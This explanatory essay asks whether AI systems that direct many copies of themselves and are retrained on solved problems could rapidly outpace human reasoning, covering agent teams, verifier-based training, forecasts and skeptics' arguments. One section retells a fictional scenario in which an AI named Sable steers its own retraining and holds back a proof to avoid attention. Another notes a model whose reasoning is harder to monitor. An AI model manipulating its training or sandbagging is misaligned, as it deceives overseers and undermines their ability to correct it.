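# Could AI systems that manage many copies of themselves and learn from solved problems rapidly surpass human reasoning?

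## What the question means and how current AI systems reason, remember and learn

Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then helps more with the next round. If each round comes faster than the last, the process is an intelligence explosion. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a survey of the idea by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Alan Turing and I. J. Good saw the possibility in the 1950s and 1960s, when the argument was purely theoretical.

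A more specific version concerns language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a model had enough working memory and pursued its goals consistently, it could assign hard problems to many copies of itself, and its developers could retrain it on the problems the copies solved. The retrained model would then manage its copies better and solve harder problems, and after enough rounds it would reason far better than people. Each step relies on technology that already exists in some form.

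### How a model reasons

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict text. It processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of output takes several hundred such passes. Developers pay by the token for both what they send and what they receive, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

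Reasoning uses the same procedure. A model that has to multiply 17 by 24 can first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, then write 408. Each intermediate result it writes becomes input to everything that follows. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. Researchers found it far more capable than earlier models, and developers could now get better answers by using more computation per question, with the same weights (Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes this history). The written steps are only part of the computation. OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps.

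### What a model can hold, and what it keeps

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. The instructions, any documents, the model's reasoning so far and the results of any tools it has used must all fit in it. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of a million tokens, roughly the length of a dozen novels, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

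Long tasks still fill the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. OpenAI concedes that each compaction can drop details, such as why an attempted fix failed. In Codex, the company's coding tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details missing from the notes. A system's working memory is therefore whatever it can hold and use during a task, whether in the window or in notes it keeps and rereads.

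Goal tracking is a separate ability to keep to the main aim and its sub-goals over a long task. A model can lose track of its goal even with plenty of room in its context window. OpenAI reports that its earlier models sometimes treated a user's mid-task correction as a new goal and lost track of the original request.

None of this changes the model's weights, which developers set during training and freeze at release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights stay the same when a user tells a model it did a good job, and that what looks like a memory of the user is a separate database the model consults. One reason for the freeze is that new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another is that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every conversation. But the freeze also limits what models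 learn from use. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel estimated that 30 to 50% of a lab's computing power goes to running models for users, and complained that almost none of that activity improves the model.

Good notes recover some of the loss. The agent in *Learning on the Job* (2026) had frozen weights and an external memory that accumulated verdicts on its past work and corrections to it. With Mistral Large as the model, the agent's single-try success rate was 2.6 times that of a baseline that could only look things up in a fixed store. The agent also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed, and the memory stayed useful when the researchers transferred it to a different model.

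Researchers are also trying to let models keep learning after training, when their weights are normally frozen. In October 2026 Google published a method that alternates a "wake" phase, in which the model holds new information in short-term components, with an offline "sleep" phase, which moves that information into new long-term weights. When tested on learning languages one after another, the model forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. People still set the training rules in this method. Liu (2026) went further in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, letting a model with 27 billion weights inspect its own graded answers and edit its weights directly, without a training run. Its accuracy on problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 percentage points. In flagship products,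 though, what a model learns in one session changes its weights only if the developer trains it again.

### Agents, copies and teams

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Given a bug to fix, it reads the error message, reasons about the cause, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the result and goes round again. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of such systems, write one turn of the loop as a product of two probabilities:

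π(z, a | h) = π(z | h) × π(a | h, z)

Here h is the history so far, z is the reasoning the model writes, and a is the action it then takes, which depends on that reasoning. The result of the action joins the history, and the next turn begins.

An agent's tools can include a command that starts another session of the same model. The new copy has the same weights and therefore the same skills, but its context window contains only the instructions that the first agent writes for it. Copies that never communicate are equivalent to repeated attempts. In the best-of-N method, a verifier, which is a program that scores answers without human judgement, picks the best of N such attempts. Copies that exchange information while working on one task form a team, with or without a manager.

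In a common arrangement, a lead agent divides up a task and hands the parts to subagents that work in parallel. The appeal is partly speed and partly memory, since a lone agent on a big software project has to keep both the whole plan and the current detail in one context window. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, therefore gave the two jobs to different agents. Planners only break a goal into smaller and smaller tasks, and workers only write code. The workers can run on cheaper models, so the agents in a team are not always copies of one another. The agents record their decisions in shared design documents, because without shared records two planners would sometimes build the same thing in incompatible ways. They also maintain a "field guide" of surprising findings, with a fixed line limit, which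 every new agent receives at startup.

A team of AI agents can also build such a system for itself. Anthropic ran an early version of Fable 5.2 as a lead agent with 999 helpers and asked it to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but did not specify how the agents should coordinate. Within ten minutes the lead had set up five tables in a shared database, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. The details come from a Russian news report, iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026).

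Teamwork of this kind comes partly from training. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told interviewers that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message one another. Earlier reasoning models had learned to work alone, and incoming messages disrupted them, according to Understanding AI.

### Learning from solved problems

A checkable problem is one for which a reliable verifier exists, such as writing code that has a good set of tests or writing a formal proof. Checkable problems make it possible to train AI systems through reinforcement learning with a verifier.

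Suppose a model makes eight independent attempts at a programming problem, and two pass the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average score is 0.25. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used method, compares each attempt with the group by subtracting the average from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. The training software then adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. It caps the size of each adjustment, and a penalty keeps the model from moving too far from a reference version of itself. The next time the model tries a similar problem, perhaps three attempts in eight will pass.

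Labs repeat this over enormous numbers of tasks. Patel describes a thousand agents working on the same task in parallel, each with an identical copy of the software. Unlike best-of-N, which yields one good answer and leaves the model unchanged, retraining on solved problems changes the weights, making the kinds of reasoning that led to verified solutions more likely across tasks. When all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the update is zero. The argument over the limits of reinforcement learning starts from this case.

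The strictest verifier for mathematics is a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language in which a proof is a piece of code. To prove that the square of an even number is even, a mathematician writes the number as 2k, shows that its square is 2 × (2k²), and cites a rule for each step. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already checked. Human referees are slower and less certain. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

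A Lean proof must include even the obvious steps, so it can be very long. The first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September 2026, runs to 13 million lines. A Lean check doesn't establish whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so Anthropic compared its statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The company also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no unproved placeholders, as it reports in *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

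### Three meanings of "surpass human reasoning"

In early December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon the next day, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Their ranking depends on the measure. Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger TheZvi pointed out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that this lead disappears if Fable runs one setting below its maximum effort. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable at about 5% of the cost per task.

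Whether any of these systems surpasses human reasoning depends on what the phrase means. It can mean beating experts on problems whose answers the examiner already has. AI systems have done this in mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems.

Surpassing human reasoning can also mean solving open problems that the best human teams could not. This has happened, again in mathematics. For more than a decade, the best known result on small gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. An unreleased OpenAI model, running as 10,000 agents, solved the far more famous Navier–Stokes problem. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did not solve an open problem, since Wiles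 had already proved the theorem.

In the most demanding sense, surpassing human reasoning means having better judgement than people across fields, including about which problems to pursue. Reports on how close current models come are mixed. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines artificial general intelligence as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. It rates Fable 5.2 "almost" there by that standard, though the model still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. TheZvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom, saying that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

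The argument about copies and retraining concerns this last meaning, which is close to superintelligence, or AI more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. Most of the striking evidence so far comes from set problems and open problems in mathematics. 80,000 Hours argues that superintelligence need not involve deeper insight than any human has. Minds about as good as the best human, running sixty times faster and sharing whatever any one of them learned, would also outperform human organizations, so a team of copies might surpass people even if no single copy did.

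### Steady and accelerating progress

"Rapidly" is also ambiguous, because progress can be very fast and still steady. Suppose some measure of AI ability doubles every 12 months. After four years it has grown sixteenfold, and the next doubling still takes a year. If each doubling instead takes three quarters as long as the one before (12 months, then 9, then just under 7), the sixteenfold gain arrives after about 33 months. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into the first four years, so something else, such as the supply of chips or the time that experiments take, would have to stop the process. Only this second pattern is an intelligence explosion. A lab that triples its pace once and then holds it has only sped up, but it may still overtake human researchers.

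Which pattern to expect depends largely on the returns to research effort, meaning how much extra progress a given increase in effort produces. 80,000 Hours asks whether doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips held constant, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If AI systems do the research, better algorithms let the same chips do more of it, which increases research effort. If each doubling of effort more than doubles quality, each round of improvement takes less time than the last. If it exactly doubles quality, the pace holds steady. If it less than doubles quality, each round takes longer than the last, unless more chips make up the difference.

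## The case for a rapid rise past human reasoning

No single person wrote the argument about copies and retraining. People have added parts of it since 1965, and most of them defend only some of its steps. Joined together, the steps run as follows:

1. Current models reason well, and what holds them back on long tasks is mostly a shortage of working memory and goal tracking. This assumes that long tasks fail because the model forgets something or drifts from its aim, and that its individual steps of reasoning are sound.
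2. Developers can supply more of both. Larger context windows and better notes give a model more room, but it also has to find the right item in its notes at the moment it needs it.
3. A system with enough memory and a firm hold on its goal can direct many copies of itself. For this to work, the problem has to divide into parts, and the managing copy has to be able to tell good work from bad.
4. The copies solve problems that one run cannot. Since they all have the same weights, this step takes for granted that they don't all fail in the same way. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance is zero, a hundred copies that never communicate do no better than one.
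5. Retraining makes those solutions routine, so that a single copy can soon do what used to take a team. Here the developers need a trustworthy way to recognise a solution, and the model has to learn a method that works on other problems too.
6. The better model starts the next round from a higher level. The hidden assumption is that each round gains enough to make up for the greater difficulty of the next.

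The conclusion depends on some of the six more than others. If faulty reasoning turned out to limit current models more than poor memory does, retraining might fix that too. The manager doesn't have to be an AI, since people can write the software that hands out the work, and in best-of-N the copies need no manager at all. But the copies do have to outperform a single run, because otherwise the model would learn nothing new from retraining. Retraining also has to pass that ability on to the model, or every hard problem will keep taking as much computation as the first. And the gains have to carry over from round to round, or developers will get a single improvement rather than a rapid rise.

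Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the forecast that AI will soon do all AI research from the forecast that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. A lab could automate all its research and still find each round of progress slower than the one before. Researchers such as Davidson and Eth use growth models to try to work out when that would happen.

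The argument also needs a premise missing from the list, that skill at checkable problems carries over to other problems. A verifier can score the copies only on checkable problems, but the conclusion is about judgement in every field. Someone who doubts this premise could still accept 80,000 Hours' weaker conclusion about fast copies at human level.

More memory would also widen the range of problems on which models can be retrained. A researcher who picks a direction for an AI project may wait months for any sign that the choice was good. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* points out that when feedback is this slow, running many very long attempts makes it more likely that at least one contains a success the model can learn from. Developers can do this only if the model has enough memory to handle attempts of that length.

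### From Good's machine to agents with memory

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. His reasoning covers only the last step on the list, in which a better machine starts the next round from a higher level. Good started from a machine that had already surpassed human ability, and his argument doesn't depend on copies or retraining.

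In a 2008 blog post titled "Hard Takeoff", Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded an institute to study the risks of advanced AI, argued that human scientists can improve their knowledge and tools but cannot redesign their brains, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own code would not have that limit. He expected such self-improvement either to stall or to accelerate rapidly. Progress at a pace people could comfortably follow would require returns to diminish at just the right rate, which he considered an unlikely coincidence. Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that edits its own program, but a language model's abilities lie in its weights, which developers adjust by training, so retraining now takes the place of self-editing in his argument.

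The part of this argument about memory and goals dates from the spring of 2023, when independent developers began to wrap GPT-4 in programs such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI. AutoGPT had the model split a user's goal into subgoals, then called the model again to judge whether each one was complete. It also saved its earlier work in text files and pasted whatever seemed relevant back into the context window. It performed poorly, often getting stuck in loops or sidetracked.

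These faults resembled those of people with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who may also repeat themselves and lose track of a task. Executive function is the ability to choose goals, direct attention and check progress, and episodic memory is the recall of particular past events. The 2023 argument was that a language model on its own has a superb automatic command of language but very little executive function or episodic memory. Adding both would help more than adding only one, because they work together. For example, an agent that failed to order something from a website could use executive function to identify the step that went wrong, and episodic memory to recall how it got past a similar step on another site.

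This was an argument for the first two steps. It had little to do with copies and relied on people writing better programs around a model whose weights stayed the same. Most of the parts of such programs now exist, including notes that carry over between context windows and searchable records of earlier work. But training has contributed more than was predicted to both long reasoning and teamwork, where the 2023 programs relied on scripted prompts.

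### A scenario for 2027

All six steps appear in *AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025 as a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

In the January 2027 chapter, OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-2 almost continuously, updating its weights every day with data that the previous day's version produced. By March, thousands of Agent-2 copies are working as researchers, and with their help the company makes two breakthroughs. The first expands the model's memory. A model that reasons in writing can pass only about 17 bits of information to its next step with each token. OpenBrain lets its model pass along the internal lists of thousands of numbers from which it computes each token,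 which could carry more than a thousand times as much. The model also stores long-term memories in that form. The second breakthrough is a better version of iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers use a lot of computation on long reasoning and many copies to get better answers than one run would give, then train the next model to reach such answers directly.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Yet the company's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is not the only bottleneck and extra coders bring diminishing returns. The best human researchers remain useful for their research taste, their sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

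By September a single copy of the next model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at fifty times human speed, and its algorithms improve fifty times as fast as they would with human researchers alone. Between March and September the number of copies grows by half and their speed by two thirds, while the speedup in algorithmic progress rises from fourfold to fiftyfold. Most of the acceleration in the story therefore has to come from better research judgement in each copy. If retraining fails to improve that judgement, the speedup stays closer to fourfold.

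Most of this has not happened yet, but some of it has happened earlier than in the story. There, OpenBrain doesn't begin training its models on tasks that a thousand copies must tackle together until Agent-3 exists. OpenAI already trains some models alongside other agents, and Anthropic has run a lead agent with 999 helpers. Flagship products are not yet retrained daily, and models still lack research taste. In *The short age of dragon riders*, the physicist Antoine Tilloy (2026) rates the best public models above most theoretical physicists, himself included, at most technical tasks, but below the best researchers at coming up with good questions or getting out of a dead end. He doubts that this weakness will last, because models can now improve by solving new tasks and no longer depend on a supply of human data.

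The scenario's forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. In July 2025 they reported that changes to their model had moved its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later. By April 2026 coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines an automated coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

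In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this estimate that the real world was five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large had been less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. These forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

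The new forecasts rest heavily on one report, and outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Other forecasters have changed their estimates less. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post on the update, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In the conversation *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about 20%.

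### Sable's overnight run

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares told a darker version of the story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic finishes training an AI named Sable and gives it a batch of mathematics problems. Sable has a long-term memory more like a person's, so it can remember what it learns. It also performs better the more machines it runs on, which Galvanic's scientists call a parallel scaling law. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the retelling* quotes the book and lists the changes made for a video adaptation.

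Galvanic runs Sable for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. On each chip, Sable thinks with a hundred vectors a second, each a list of 16,384 numbers. That makes more than a trillion vectors in one night. If each vector were worth one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to think that many words. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the run to 200,000 brains that share memories, rather than to 200,000 people talking to each other.

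In the book, Sable knows that Galvanic will adjust its weights the next day based on its answers. While solving the problems, it therefore repeats thoughts that it wants its later versions to have more often, so that the training strengthens those thoughts along with the mathematics. One of the problems is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Sable could prove it but holds back to avoid attention.

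Sable's story is a fictional scenario inside a nonfiction book, and its pace was adjusted for effect. *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, an online answer to readers, explains that the story would have felt less plausible if events had moved too quickly. The video makers went further, keeping Sable closer to existing technology by having it reason in tokens and run as many separate copies. They concluded that a risky scenario might not need a major breakthrough in how AI systems are built. But running separate copies matters a good deal for the argument about speed, because they have to divide a problem, brief helpers and judge their reports, which a single mind that shares every memory does not have to do.

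Part of the overnight run has since happened. OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, and in November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI #196* credits that proof to Claude and a person, Levent Alpoge. The first version was 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the result covers the generalized form of the hypothesis. Soon afterwards Anthropic proved another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which computer scientists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. These systems got their results with separate agents or with human help, without the shared mind that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable.

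### What copying, speed and shared learning would add

Even a machine that reasoned no better than a person would have some advantages, the simplest being that it can be copied. A human expert takes decades to raise and educate, whereas a company that has trained one expert model can run as many copies as its chips allow. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain needs only 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, and it uses about four times as much for the experiments those copies design. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reports that Patel told the economist Tyler Cowen he expected systems within a couple of years that match people in every kind of thinking and vastly outnumber them.

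Speed helps with reasoning that extra copies cannot shorten, where each step needs the result of the one before. A copy that thinks thirty times as fast as a person gets through a month of such reasoning in a day. With a fixed supply of chips, a company can run fewer copies faster when a problem cannot be divided. Neither speed nor extra copies help much when the researcher has to wait for something else, such as an experiment that trains a model for two weeks.

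People pass on what they learn slowly, through teaching and writing. When a developer retrains a model, every copy that runs on the new weights has the new skill at once. Between retrainings, copies can share only what they put into messages and files. If retraining rewards a bad habit, all the retrained copies acquire it, and they may not detect it in one another because their weights are identical.

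### Amodei's country of geniuses and Patel's change of mind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, summed up these advantages in the now common phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies could work on separate tasks or collaborate. In a later statement, quoted by a commenter in a forum discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, he said such a country could arrive in 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly no later than 2030.

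In Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to the beginnings of PhD-level work, and further in coding. He was surprised that the public did not see how close the end of the exponential was. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. Some of his remaining doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify, although he believed that skills from the tasks used in training were already carrying over to them. A country of geniuses is a very large population at one level of ability, which does not by itself imply that the population would make itself smarter.

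Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei, used to be more doubtful. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he called the models' inability to learn on the job a huge bottleneck (Patel, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his show, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He wrote that this experience lengthened his AI timelines because the models lacked basic abilities that humanlike work requires. As late as early 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

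On November 13, 2026, Patel announced that he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

Patel begins with evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, including METR's estimate, but progress in mathematics influenced him most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any high school competition problems, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they began to solve open problems that perhaps nobody had seriously attempted, and by the autumn a model had solved Navier–Stokes. He expects AI research to progress similarly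 once models become good enough at it.

Proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, finds very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians value a conjecture largely for the ideas that a proof might bring, so settling thousands of minor conjectures would not satisfy them. An AI lab mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, so trying thousands of minor recipes and combining ideas from neighbouring fields could be very valuable. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was published in 2017. Many researchers already knew about its central mechanism, attention, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, believes that they could have invented the transformer two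 years earlier. A persistent AI that had read everything might have combined the existing ideas sooner.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still rates current models below people at almost everything, noting that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. But he argues that a narrow skill at AI research would be enough to produce generally capable systems, because the results of that research apply broadly. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those models are now useful in many fields. If AI researchers compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year, Patel expects the systems at the end of that year to be generally capable in the way people are.

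This version of the argument depends much less on the first two steps. Models with poor memory could start the process if they were good at research, and they could then invent better memory. But the argument depends heavily on AI research being a checkable problem. A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in building general AI lies in defining what to measure, so that a system cannot raise its score without really improving. Patel answered that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The first measure is exact and easy to run. The other two are closer to general intelligence but take more effort to run, and none of the three directly measures research taste.

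Wu also doubted that AI could automate the production of training data. Patel pointed to an experiment in which he and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in any other subject, so Patel expects AI systems that do research to be able to do both too.

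## The case for slower or narrower gains

Most people who doubt a rapid rise still expect AI to progress, but they dispute particular steps of the argument. Some say that each extra copy and each round of self-improvement will add less than the last, so progress may stay fast but will never speed itself up. Others say that the largest gains will be limited to problems whose answers can be checked, and that people and institutions will limit the pace elsewhere. A person can hold either view without the other. An economist might expect AI to master every field, but with each step taking far more resources than the last. A hospital director might expect an intelligence explosion in mathematics but little change on the wards for ten years.

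### Why more copies may add speed but little intelligence

In October 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam examined the idea that millions or billions of copies could make AI far more intelligent than humans. Twice as many copies can finish about twice as many unrelated jobs in the same time. But on his reading of the experiments so far, when a problem is too hard for one copy, the gains from adding more shrink very quickly and may stop altogether.

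With a billion copies, a small difference in how fast the gains shrink makes a very large difference to the output. Naam ranks the possible returns from strongest to weakest. In the strongest case, doubling the input more than doubles the output, and in the next, output exactly doubles. Below that come power laws, in which output equals input raised to an exponent smaller than 1, so doubling the output takes 2^(1/exponent) times the input. Logarithmic returns are weaker still, because each doubling of the input adds the same fixed amount. The table extends his figures to a billion copies. For the logarithmic case, it assumes that the first doubling of copies adds 7%, as it does in a power law with an exponent of 0.1.

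| Returns | Input needed to double the output | Output of a billion copies, relative to one |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponent 1) | 2 times | 1 billion |
| Exponent 0.5 | 4 times | about 32,000 |
| Exponent 0.2 | 32 times | about 63 |
| Exponent 0.1 | 1,024 times | about 8 |
| Logarithmic | about 16,000 times, then 240 million times for the next doubling | about 3 |

On the lowest rung even successive tenfold increases add less and less, and the output may reach a ceiling.

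These differences determine whether self-improvement can speed up. Suppose each round of research lets the same chips run twice as many copies, and each round requires 20% more research than the last. With an exponent of 0.5, twice as many copies do 41% more research, so each round takes about 15% less time than the last. With an exponent of 0.1, they do only 7% more, so each round takes about 12% longer. With logarithmic returns, the copies add a fixed amount of research per round while the work required grows by a fixed percentage, so the rounds eventually get longer, whatever the starting numbers. Naam concludes that logarithmic returns are too weak to sustain the process.

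Naam contrasts this with what forecasters assume. In an illustrative model by Davidson and Eth, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling research labor makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, which would be on the top rung. Naam thinks the best evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. OpenAI's use of 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't change his mind, because the number of agents doesn't measure how much the later thousands contributed. In Amodei's country of geniuses, each inhabitant is already smarter than a Nobel Prize winner, so the phrase presupposes the intelligence that the copies are supposed to supply.

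Naam acknowledges that he has little data. He expects a self-sustaining process to need conceptual breakthroughs, and doubts that copies of today's models will keep making them. But he also acknowledges that agents may learn to divide problems better, and that the limit may lie in the structure of machine-learning problems, which nobody has measured well.

The philosopher Toby Ord has a more worrying estimate. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord treats a team of agents as another way to apply computation to a question. A team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance, but because the four ran in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents helped about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. That corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, which is high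 on Naam's ladder. Ord had hoped for a lower number because a high one makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

Ord and Naam can both be right about what they measure. Ord's exponent compares a team with a single agent that works for longer, whereas Naam asks how much harder a problem the team can solve. If one agent gains little from five times as many tokens, the team gains little too. Also, many of the curves behind Naam's argument show test scores, which flatten as they approach 100%. The growth models use research output, which has no such ceiling.

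Most of the evidence may also predate the teamwork training that OpenAI now gives some of its models. According to Understanding AI, Noam Brown was still comparing AI systems to cavemen in 2025 because they worked in isolation. Experiments on agents without that training may understate what a team can add, although they can't show by how much.

### Friction inside the labs

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training language models, agrees that AI is becoming central to building AI but expects losses at every stage. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he lists three conditions for recursive self-improvement: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each new model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. He thinks friction will stop all three from holding, and that in hindsight progress will look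 closer to linear than exponential.

Agents can automate only a narrow part of research, which is one reason gains could be slower. They are already good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. Patel counts that error among the best measures of AI progress, but Lambert sees a long-standing gap between models' measured accuracy and how productive users find them. In post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, he estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, which researchers have to gain without making the model worse at other tasks. The best researchers track many measures at once and get many ideas to work together. AutoML, a set of methods for finding model designs and settings automatically, generated great excitement while Lambert was a doctoral student between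 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

He considers the limits of parallel work a bigger problem. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the speedup from dividing a job among n workers when only a share p of the job can be divided:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If nine tenths of a research project can be divided among copies of an AI system, ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred copies 9.2 times as fast, and a million copies just under ten times as fast. Lambert thinks the part that is hard to divide is the intuition of a few top researchers and the time their experiments take. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, and each copy needs a worthwhile task. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but fewer people can use thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of three hundred good tasks a day. Lambert expects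 AI managers to face the same limit soon.

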